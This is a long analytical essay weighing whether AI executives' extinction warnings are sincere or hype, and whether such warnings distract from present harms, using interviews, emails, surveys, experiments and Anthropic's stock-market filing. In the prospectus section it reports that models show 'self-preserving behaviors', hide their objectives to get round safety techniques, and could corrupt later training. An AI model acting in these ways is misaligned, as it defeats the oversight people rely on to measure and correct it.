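If companies warn of catastrophe because it is profitable, the people making the most money from AI should warn of it most. In December 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely tested this in the newsletter Obsolete by collecting what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about human extinction. These companies had done very well in the two years since OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nvidia's market value, for example, had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion. Yet Lovely found only one current leader, Elon Musk, who had said outright that AI might end humanity.

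Most of the other leaders played down the danger. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that rivals people in every area. When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg of Meta in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called the idea "overhyped" in 2018, and in 2023 Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it. Tim Cook of Apple responded to a question about extinction by calling for regulation. Sundar Pichai of Google came closest to a warning, conceding in April 2023 that humanity might at some point lose control of AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction.

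This is good evidence against the theory that "Big Tech" as a whole invented the story. It is much weaker evidence about the three laboratories whose leaders do warn, and Lovely conceded to a reader that the case for the hype accusation is strongest there. Commercial interest could even explain the pattern he found. A young laboratory has to raise money on what its technology may become, so talk of enormous future power helps it, whereas Microsoft and Amazon have older businesses that alarmed lawmakers might start to regulate. The pattern could also reflect who founded the laboratories, since people who expected very powerful AI long before everyone else were the most likely to start companies to build it, and probably also the most likely to fear it.

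Comparing executives within one company avoids part of this problem, because they answer to the same shareholders. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed the 2023 extinction statement within weeks of Nadella's remark to WIRED. Hassabis, who runs DeepMind for Google, also signed it, and his warnings go further than Pichai's. If what executives say simply followed their company's interest, the two at each company should have agreed.

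In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 10 percent or more. Alexander concludes that people inside the companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people outside. The survey shows that the belief is common among people with nothing to sell, but it isn't evidence of why a chief executive chooses to repeat it.

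By 2026 some warnings from the specialist laboratories had become more specific. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said that racing towards AI that builds its own improved successors was risky, and Fortune (2026) reports that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), joined its board that September. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes him as expecting that, without better methods, humanity would permanently lose control of superintelligence, after which "most people could die". Musk has put the risk as high as 20 percent. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, now runs his own AI company, which Alexander says is worth $3 billion, and still says he isn't worried. That he kept this view after changing employer is some evidence of his sincerity, though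 playing down the danger suits both businesses.

### Warnings before there were products

Sam Altman published his best-known warning in February 2015, before OpenAI existed. He wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June, while helping to set up OpenAI, he said that AI would most likely end the world but there would be great companies in the meantime.

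Dario Amodei's record goes back further, to October 2013, when he was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. That month he took part in a long discussion with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit working on how to make a superintelligent machine safe. Accounts of the meeting show him as more sceptical than Alexander suggests in citing it as proof that company leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky described an AI told to maximise smiles that fills the universe with smiling faces. According to MIRI's (2014) summary, Amodei and another guest found this whole class of failures implausible. They also thought it should not be too hard to inspect the internal state of an AI that only answers questions. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Amodei says he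 is "skeptical" that an AI built from parts nobody can fully understand would necessarily be dangerous.

Amodei was interested in the problem well before he could profit from it, and became more alarmed later. In 2016 he, Christiano and others wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how machine-learning systems might cause accidents. By July 2017 he was working at OpenAI, and in a podcast interview that month he said that he worked mainly on safety and talked about getting rival organisations to cooperate as more of them joined the field. His growing alarm has at least two explanations. AI improved enormously after 2013, which gave him reasons to change his mind, and over the same years he came to lead a company whose reputation depends on taking the danger seriously.

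David Krueger, an AI researcher who says he was in the field long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, told Canadian parliamentarians that the public-relations theory is "demonstrably false". In his testimony, reproduced on openparliament.ca, he says the concerns go back decades. He thinks the chief executives see that they are a few years from building something that frightens them, and want somebody to step in and defuse the race. He says they carry on because they assume that no one will, and that a competitor would build it anyway. He also mentions the desire to make "tons of money", and allows that they may sometimes exaggerate to hype their products.

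The dates of the early statements can only show where the belief came from. A founder who honestly feared AI in 2015 may discover in 2023 that saying so impresses investors, and say it more often. The same incentive can work without anyone making a cynical decision. If investors and recruits prefer founders who talk about AI as the most powerful technology in history, founders who sincerely believe it will attract more money and better staff, and after ten years the leading companies will be run by people whose real beliefs help them raise money and hire. The early statements rule out the version of the hype accusation in which executives made up the danger after they had a product, but not the more modest version in which they make use of a fear they really have.

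### Tone and revenue

Lovely noticed that the warnings had softened by 2024 as the companies grew, the opposite of what we would expect if they were hype. He blamed investors, lawyers and, above all, fear of regulation. The table tracks statements by Altman and Amodei from 2015, and continues for Amodei after Lovely's survey ends. The last entry comes from *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), written under a pen name by Nate Soares, who heads MIRI and thinks Anthropic plays down the danger.

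| Date | Speaker and audience | Message |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Altman, on his blog | Superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival |
| May 2023 | Altman and Amodei, in a joint public statement | Reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority |
| November 2023 | Altman, in an interview | He does not think that everyone will go extinct, and expects the best world ever |
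| September 2024 | Altman, in the essay "The Intelligence Age" | The only downside he specifies is change in the labour market |
| October 2024 | Amodei, in the essay "Machines of Loving Grace" | How good the world could be if AI goes well |
| 2025 | Amodei, to Axios | A 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" |
| January 2026 | Amodei, in the essay "The Adolescence of Technology" | Five kinds of danger, including AI systems that go rogue |
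| September 2026 | Amodei, to the television journalist Anderson Cooper | The chance that things go wrong is "not all that high" |

Altman fits Lovely's account well. Within six months of signing the extinction statement, he told an interviewer that he did not expect extinction. When Fox News later asked him about AI taking over, he replied that the internet was already smarter than any one person and that people were good at living with powerful tools. He may have changed his mind, or he may have found the warning useful for attracting money and talent and then awkward once lawmakers were listening.

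Amodei's case is less clear. His most optimistic essay was partly a conscious answer to his reputation as a "doomer", and afterwards he went back to giving alarming odds while Anthropic's revenue grew. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts revenue for the first half of 2025 at $1.16 billion, so sales grew fourteenfold in a year. People who think the warnings sell Claude will take this as confirmation. It is harder to reconcile with the view that success makes executives cautious, at least until September 2026, when Amodei became evasive as the company prepared to sell shares. Two men who each changed tone once or twice are too few to establish a reliable pattern.

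### What they write in private

If company leaders are sincere, they should say much the same things in private as in public. OpenAI does not always do so. In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, the company sent European Union officials a seven-page paper on the draft AI Act. *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed the paper in TIME the following June. The draft law imposed strict duties, such as transparency, traceability and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. OpenAI argued repeatedly in 2022 that its general-purpose systems, including GPT-3 and the image generator Dall-E 2, should not fall into that category.

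Inquirer Technology's *OpenAI Lobbied For Weaker AI Regulations* quotes the paper's central passage, in which OpenAI said that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" but that people could use its capabilities in high-risk ways. International Business Times reports the reactions of two digital-rights advocates who read the paper at TIME's request. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights said OpenAI "got what they asked for". Daniel Leufer of Access Now took the message to be "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI replied that it had given officials an overview of how it deployed such systems safely. In May 2023, the month of his licensing proposal and the extinction statement, Altman also told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he later took this back.

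OpenAI played down the risk of its product while a bill was pending, as the charge of self-serving dismissal predicts. The episode also fits the combined accusation, since OpenAI wanted light duties on what it was selling and proposed heavy ones for much more capable systems. But it is poor evidence that Altman did not mean what he signed. One can consistently think that GPT-3 was fairly harmless and that a far more capable successor might not be, and eight months passed between the paper and the statement. The paper does show how little OpenAI wanted binding rules on its existing business, at a time when few people outside the industry were watching.

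The founders' emails are more personal. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails released through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and others that OpenAI published itself. The first is a message Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

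On this point, Altman told Musk much the same thing in the email as he had told the public in his blog post three months earlier. But the email could still have been self-interested, even though it was private. It was a sensible way to seek support from Musk, who was very rich, was already known for his fear of AI, and went on to help found OpenAI.

In another exchange, quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI's first chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI. He said it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". As the company got closer to building AI, it would make sense to be less open. Musk answered "Yup". So OpenAI's leaders adopted at least one idealistic stance, openness, partly because it attracted staff, and planned to give it up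 later. This alone doesn't show that they treated warnings of extinction the same way.

By 2017 some of OpenAI's co-founders had doubts about each other. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a September email in which Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and asked how it connected to his political goals. Two people who worked with Altman every day were unsure what drove him, so outsiders are unlikely to be able to tell from his essays.

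In the same year Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley presented executives with a plan to avert a "catastrophic" arms race by forming a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled to the New Yorker, in a passage Alexander quotes, that Brockman kept returning to how to raise more money and win. Hedley's account suggests that Amodei's side took the danger seriously in private, and that people with commercial priorities took part in the same discussions.

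The lawsuit went to trial in 2026 and produced more exhibits. The ones The Verge describes are mostly about control of the organisation. They show, for example, that Musk wrote much of OpenAI's mission and that Brockman and Sutskever worried about how much power he would have. Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) reproduces a text message from February 2023 in which Altman tells Musk that OpenAI has kept Google and everyone else off a path to "unilateral control". That is close to the reason Altman gave in 2015, and it mixes public spirit with competition so thoroughly that I doubt he could have separated them himself.

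No one in these messages proposes talking up extinction to win customers or burden a competitor. There is something closer to a stated motive for playing down the danger. Lovely cites Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* on a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings. By Metz's account, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. Leaders who say nothing publicly about the risk may still believe in it. Several sources have told reporters that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, thinks AI could kill everyone and regards efforts to prevent it as "speciesist".

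Less of Anthropic's private lobbying has become public. When its draft federal safety bill leaked in October 2026, its head of federal affairs said the draft turned ideas the company had advocated for months into legal language, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

### Coxon, Hubinger and the marketing theory

Coxon resigned in September 2026, weeks before Anthropic was due to publish its plans for a stock-market listing. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and added that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026)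 reports that two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account.

Axios found that people widely took Hubinger's post as either a "nightmare communications gaffe" or calculated fear marketing. In a letter calling for an international treaty on superintelligence, the British politician Darren Jones wrote that the debate ranged from "the end of humanity" to "marketing hype", and that governments had to step in either way. The letter appears in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

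If Anthropic had planned the warning, or was glad of it, its management would want to repeat it. When Cooper asked Amodei that month whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject, according to Soares, and insisted that Coxon had not mainly been criticising Anthropic. Coxon disavowed this almost at once. Amodei seems to have been trying to contain a problem. A determined critic could answer that having frightened researchers and a calm boss helps the company, because investors then hear both that the product is powerful and that somebody sensible is in charge. But the critic would have said the same if Amodei had endorsed the post, so this episode can't test the argument.

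The size of the audience is also hard to explain as the result of a plan. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar message on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 about one million. Lichtenberg thinks public anger about data centres, which had grown sharply during 2026, explains the difference, perhaps along with chance. He cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence for or against Coxon's claims.

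Alexander estimates that Coxon probably gave up equity worth millions of dollars by leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked about $2 million by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Such costly choices make it very hard to argue that the researchers are pretending to be worried. They are weaker evidence about the employers, who did not make these sacrifices.

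Hubinger stayed, which many people find harder to understand. Sean Goedecke, a writer who has spent years on the edges of the community many of these researchers came from, describes a belief that would make staying reasonable. If someone believes that a superintelligence will be built soon, and that it would be like a god if designed well and like a devil if designed badly, they have a reason to work as hard as possible at a company that might get it right.

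### The prospectus

Executives can exaggerate in interviews without much legal danger, but a company selling shares to the American public has to be more careful, because investors can sue if its registration statement misleads them. Before the filing, The State of AI observed that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" and had set the company apart from competitors. Anthropic's officers and directors would now have to sign a document on the subject, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) wondered how the lawyers would phrase it.

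Anthropic made its SEC filing public on 26 October 2026, and about 90 of its roughly 300 pages deal with risk. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the key sentence, which begins, "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", and goes on to say that sufficiently advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also says in the filing that AI systems might take harmful actions independently because of misalignment or "self-preserving behaviors", and that its most capable models have shown abilities that could help people make chemical or biological weapons.

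Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports some less familiar warnings from the filing. Anthropic warns that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also warns that, because Claude writes much of the company's code and does a growing share of its research, including its safety research, misaligned behaviour could corrupt the training of later models. The models have also become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives, and Anthropic says its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

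This section is limited evidence of what Amodei believes. A company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus may be sued if that risk comes true, while one that includes an unlikely risk loses very little, so lawyers tend to include anything that might matter. The section shows that Anthropic and its advisers thought catastrophe was worth mentioning for legal reasons. It gives no probabilities, so Amodei could think catastrophe very likely or hardly think about it at all.

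In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, the economist and business-school dean Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026) adds that the filing lists harms only insofar as they could become costs to Anthropic. It includes the risk that the company's public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". If a model caused a disaster, the victims' lawyers could cite Amodei's essays as evidence that he knew of the danger, which gives the company some reason to keep quiet about it.

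The wording of the disclosure is more informative than the fact that Anthropic made it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks the danger of extinction is real, notes that the filing mentions existential risk "only in the passive voice". He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and that it was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Seven weeks earlier, Hubinger had written "we really do earnestly believe", but the prospectus attributes the concerns to unnamed people.

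Legal caution accounts for some of the difference. Even so, the difference counts against the hype accusation, which predicts that the strongest warnings will appear where investors are reading. The opening of Anthropic's prospectus is mostly hopeful. It promises faster science, cures for major diseases, and a greater economic transformation than industrialisation or electricity brought. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes the company's unusual legal structure as consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence (“AI”) safety and responsibility". Anthropic is therefore selling both power and prudence, as The New Republic had argued, but it is not using the risk of extinction as a selling point.

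Mowshowitz also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Many of Anthropic's own researchers fear this development most. In November the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, announced a joint statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The statement complains that Anthropic warns that such AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". The signatories believe the danger is real, but they object to Anthropic's use of safety as a brand and say the company behaves as if the danger were smaller than its leaders have said.

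In the filing, Anthropic also warns investors that its positions on regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officials might investigate the company, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. As with the rest of the risk section, listing a possible harm doesn't show that it has happened. But several of the disputes in the filing had already begun, including a court case over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic says in the filing that it has supported political groups and spoken out on AI policy,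 and that it expects to continue doing both.

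## Whether catastrophe warnings crowd out present harms

A sincere warning can still do harm if it draws people away from more useful work. The distraction claim is that warnings of AI catastrophe have pulled attention from work on present harms. Testing it doesn't require knowing what Altman or Amodei really believes, because the claim is about the warnings' effect on other people.

The claim that catastrophe warnings crowd out present harms is hard to test. Interest in almost everything to do with AI has grown since the release of ChatGPT, so the number of news stories about algorithmic bias could double and still be lower than it would have been without the extinction stories. The share of AI coverage about bias could also halve without anyone dropping the subject, if catastrophe attracted readers who had ignored AI before. A good test needs some estimate of what would have happened without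 the warnings.

### The argument in premises

People have made the distraction claim mostly in interviews, blogs and opinion pieces. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned such statements into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

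- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives dominate the policy debate while arguing that they should regulate themselves.
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Politicians aim their bills at AI that does not exist yet.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

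Investment in generative AI grew to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. Swoboda and colleagues say there is "no evidence" that warnings caused this. They think ChatGPT did, and that it also made people worry more about existential risk. This explanation is more likely, but the warnings could still have been a smaller cause, and Swoboda and colleagues cite no study that tried to separate the two. Their argument that extra money could pay for work on both kinds of harm is stronger, because it means that even if warnings do attract investors, it does not follow that anybody has neglected discrimination.

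On the second effect, they reply that executives were powerful long before talking about extinction. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their products, usually by minimising the danger. Many signatories of the extinction statement were academics or others with no AI company to promote.

Their reply on framing is weaker. They mention that Google took its Gemini image generator offline in February 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, which Pichai called "unacceptable". But a company has to respond to a public embarrassment, whatever it would rather discuss. They also argue that frightening lawmakers is a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened lawmakers may pass stricter rules on today's products too.

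On the fourth effect, Swoboda and colleagues cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 but vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. This was a good answer when they wrote it, but California has since passed SB 53, so legislators do now write laws about future dangers. That does not mean they dropped other bills to do it. The British government's 2023 summit emphasised existential risk, but Swoboda and colleagues compare it to a climate summit, which concentrates on global warming and leaves air pollution to others. A House of Lords committee said that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation, as *How could the United Nations Global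 Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports.

Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention is not always zero-sum. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias might pay to clean the data that models learn from, and someone worried about extinction might think this useless. They still conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported".

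Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter and has an obvious interest in this conclusion. The paper gives his affiliation on its title page, and readers can check each step of the argument. The affiliation matters most where the paper treats a lack of evidence as a point for its own side. People who make the distraction claim ought to supply evidence for it, but so should anyone who says that concern about extinction helps other causes. Swoboda and colleagues have only what they call "suggestive" evidence that it helps, mainly Google searches and grants up to 2023.

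### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments, with 10,800 participants, that tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered their hypotheses beforehand, which makes it harder to choose a convenient result afterward. The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All of them came from Prolific, a service that recruits research participants, and nobody took part twice.

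Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence, another read five about AI's present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would read about different topics in the same tone.

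Participants then rated outcomes of AI. The first study asked how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each one. Hoes and Gilardi later thought this question mixed up two things, so the second study asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third study asked about capability, likelihood and impact. The table shows the effect of reading the catastrophe headlines compared with reading nothing, in points on the rating scale.

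| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 (significant) | | +0.25 (significant) |
| The same | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (significant) | | +0.12 |
| The same | 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

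"Significant" here means significant after correcting for the number of tests. The three studies had 69 registered hypotheses in total, enough that a few would appear significant by chance without the correction.

The catastrophe headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. In the first study they also made people think it more capable of causing present harms, which is the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts. The only result that favours that claim is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which just missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The third study was larger and did not reproduce it. Its coefficients and p-values imply that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely on each of the three ten-point questions about present harms. If the fall in the second study was real, something particular to that study caused it, perhaps the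 British half of the sample or having each person rate only one statement of each kind.

In the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to cause them. Yet they thought the impact would be about the same if either happened, which is odd if they were picturing human extinction. Some of them may not have taken the headlines very literally, in which case the experiment tested the effects of fairly mild fear.

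### What five headlines cannot show

The control group read nothing, so the experiment measured the effect of adding catastrophe stories without displacing other coverage. Space on a newspaper's front page is limited, and an editor who runs a story about extinction leaves out another one, perhaps an investigation of a welfare algorithm. Readers may care as much as before about welfare algorithms in general, but they will not hear about that one.

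A survey respondent can rate both dangers as serious, but a legislative committee with time for only one hearing has to choose a subject, and a foundation that makes a grant has less money left for other applicants. The experiments are good evidence against the psychological version of the distraction claim, in which fear of one danger drives out fear of another. They barely test the version about hearings and budgets, which was the one that worried people like Gebru. The participants also saw the headlines only once, while officials have heard such warnings for years, often from people they admire. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

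Some campaigners doubt that warnings of extinction hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting public pressure, because people avoid thinking about death and cannot see themselves in the story. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Most of them work for advocacy groups that want the public to act, so they have a practical reason to find out what works. If they are right, warnings of catastrophe are a poor way to distract the public. But a company that wanted to distract lawmakers would not need the public. They also wrote ten months before Coxon's resignation post reached 100 million views.

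### What companies say to officials

Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews from January and February 2024 are better evidence about lawmakers. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in America and Europe. Each heard a prepared list of ways companies influence policy and said which mattered most for AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews | What interviewees described |
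|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that rules would lose America its race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, lobbying through trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding the laboratories whose research officials rely on |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of models and their training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials wanting to be close to admired executives |
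| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles, events held jointly with news outlets |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Money for candidates who oppose regulation |

Catastrophe warnings would distract from present harms through agenda-setting, which came first in the interviews. But the interviewees' examples were mostly arguments for less regulation: the race with China, the economic value of open-source software, and a supposed choice between safety and innovation.

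Interviewees also described companies using one present harm to hide another. An AI ethics researcher said that the focus on text and image generators lets people ignore the use of AI in policing, surveillance and war. One interviewee said companies treated demographic diversity in generated pictures as the "holy grail" of AI ethics, but thought it was a tiny part of the problem. So a company can distract people from surveillance without mentioning extinction, and a legislative agenda limited to present harms could still suit the industry.

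Companies had also urged governments to regulate particular uses of AI and leave general-purpose systems alone. This would draw lawmakers' attention to current uses of AI, in hospitals or banks, and away from the companies that train the models. If the distraction claim were true, we would expect companies to do nearly the opposite.

One example does fit the claim. Anthropic had published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its precautions to how dangerous its models become. Some interviewees worried that voluntary documents like this were setting the agenda for regulation. A legislator who started from Anthropic's policy would probably write a law about catastrophic risk and might not think to address discrimination.

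Most interviewees feared weak rules or none. Interviewees also mentioned rules that stressed certain goals too much and neglected others, the outcome closest to the distraction claim. They disagreed on what the goals should be, suggesting 14 between them. Only three interviews touched on the use of AI policy to affect competition, and in two of those the expert was doubtful. One pointed out that AI companies had yet to commercialise their products successfully, and the other thought that talk of regulatory barriers to entry "simply doesn't apply" when training a model costs billions.

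These counts measure how often a subject came up, not how much difference it made. The sample was small and came partly from referrals. In early 2024 no government in America, Britain or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so interviewees might give different answers now.

### Narratives in the news

Abeba Birhane and colleagues at the AI Accountability Lab looked for corporate influence in 100 news articles and counted 249 instances of their 27 mechanisms of influence. They also recorded how companies and officials justified their actions. They found justifications in 49 of the articles and sorted them into 11 groups, none of which was about catastrophe. The most common was "regulation stifles innovation", in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15, and then appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness.

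Warnings of catastrophe are absent from this list, where we would expect to find them if they were the industry's main tool for avoiding rules. They had a good chance to appear, because about a third of the Reuters articles came from the months around the British summit, when existential risk was in the headlines. Their absence is some evidence that companies usually resist regulation with more ordinary arguments about cost and growth.

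It is not strong evidence, partly because the researchers collected reasons that people gave for weakening or escaping rules. A chief executive who calls for a global agency to prevent extinction gives no such reason, even if the speech pushes discrimination off the agenda. Distraction works through omission, which is hard to detect by coding people's statements. The mechanisms could also include warnings under another name. "Hyping technologies" covers promoting what AI can do on the basis of speculation, and a coder who distrusts warnings of extinction might put them there.

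The choice of articles also strongly affected the results. Researchers had shared the first 25 among themselves because the articles were about corporate capture. The other 75 were all from Reuters and came from a search that began with 24,629 results. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first set and 3 percent of the second. Two people coded each article independently. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled the differences by discussion. The study describes itself as descriptive and does not try to measure how much capture there is, so its percentages are not estimates for the news in general.

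The same paper cites other research that suggests a simpler reason why present harms might get too little coverage. An analysis of about 1,000 articles on AI found that journalists quoted company representatives far more than anyone else, and that nobody from civil society was among the 25 most-quoted people or organisations. At the New York Times, technology companies supplied 67 percent of the quotations and civil society 6 percent. Those choices about whom to quote would make it hard for critics of discrimination and surveillance to be heard even if nobody warned of extinction.

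### The demand for more evidence

Companies and their allies have also argued that the danger is unproven, both for catastrophic risks and for present harms. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that governments should not depart from existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. The congresswoman Zoe Lofgren and colleagues objected to California's 2024 bill, saying there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford centre, called action against discrimination by AI "a solution in search of a problem".

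Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence before regulating AI to the defence used by the tobacco industry in the 1960s and later by the fossil fuel industry, when demands for more research delayed regulation for years. The argument works equally well against rules on hiring software and on biological weapons, which suggests that people worried about either have a common opponent. But it isn't always a tactic. Casper and colleagues say that the people who call for more evidence are a varied group, and they include Narayanan and Kapoor, who have long criticised the industry's claims.

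Companies that want policy to follow the evidence might be expected to supply a lot of it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, checked this using the written comments that anyone can submit when an American federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information. They used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments, which responded to 40 requests for comment about AI from 10 agencies. They left out comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from private individuals.

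Businesses cited less than every other kind of organisation. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups included more than twice as many citations as businesses, and trade associations about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which cited mainly websites. Tran and colleagues found little support, at least in public comments, for the idea that companies win by overwhelming regulators with technical material.

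The companies may still have influence. They can also reach officials through channels such as lobbying, testimony and the press, and earlier research that Tran and colleagues discuss found that businesses affect final rules more than other commenters do. A laboratory may cite little because it is describing its own models, which nobody else has studied.

The study did not record which harms the comments were about, so we cannot tell from it whether companies steered regulators towards catastrophe. Researchers could label each passage in the same 2,664 comments as being about catastrophic risk, present harms or neither, and see whether OpenAI and Anthropic write about extinction more than universities do. They could also check whether an agency's final document follows the companies' emphasis.

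### Counting documents and grants

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) is the largest count of what American officials write about AI. It covers 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed, and checks each for 24 kinds of risk. Security, robustness (whether a system works reliably) and governance failures came up most. Social, economic and environmental harms came up much less, as did newer worries such as what happens when many AI systems interact. Most documents that mentioned a risk gave it no more than a few sentences.

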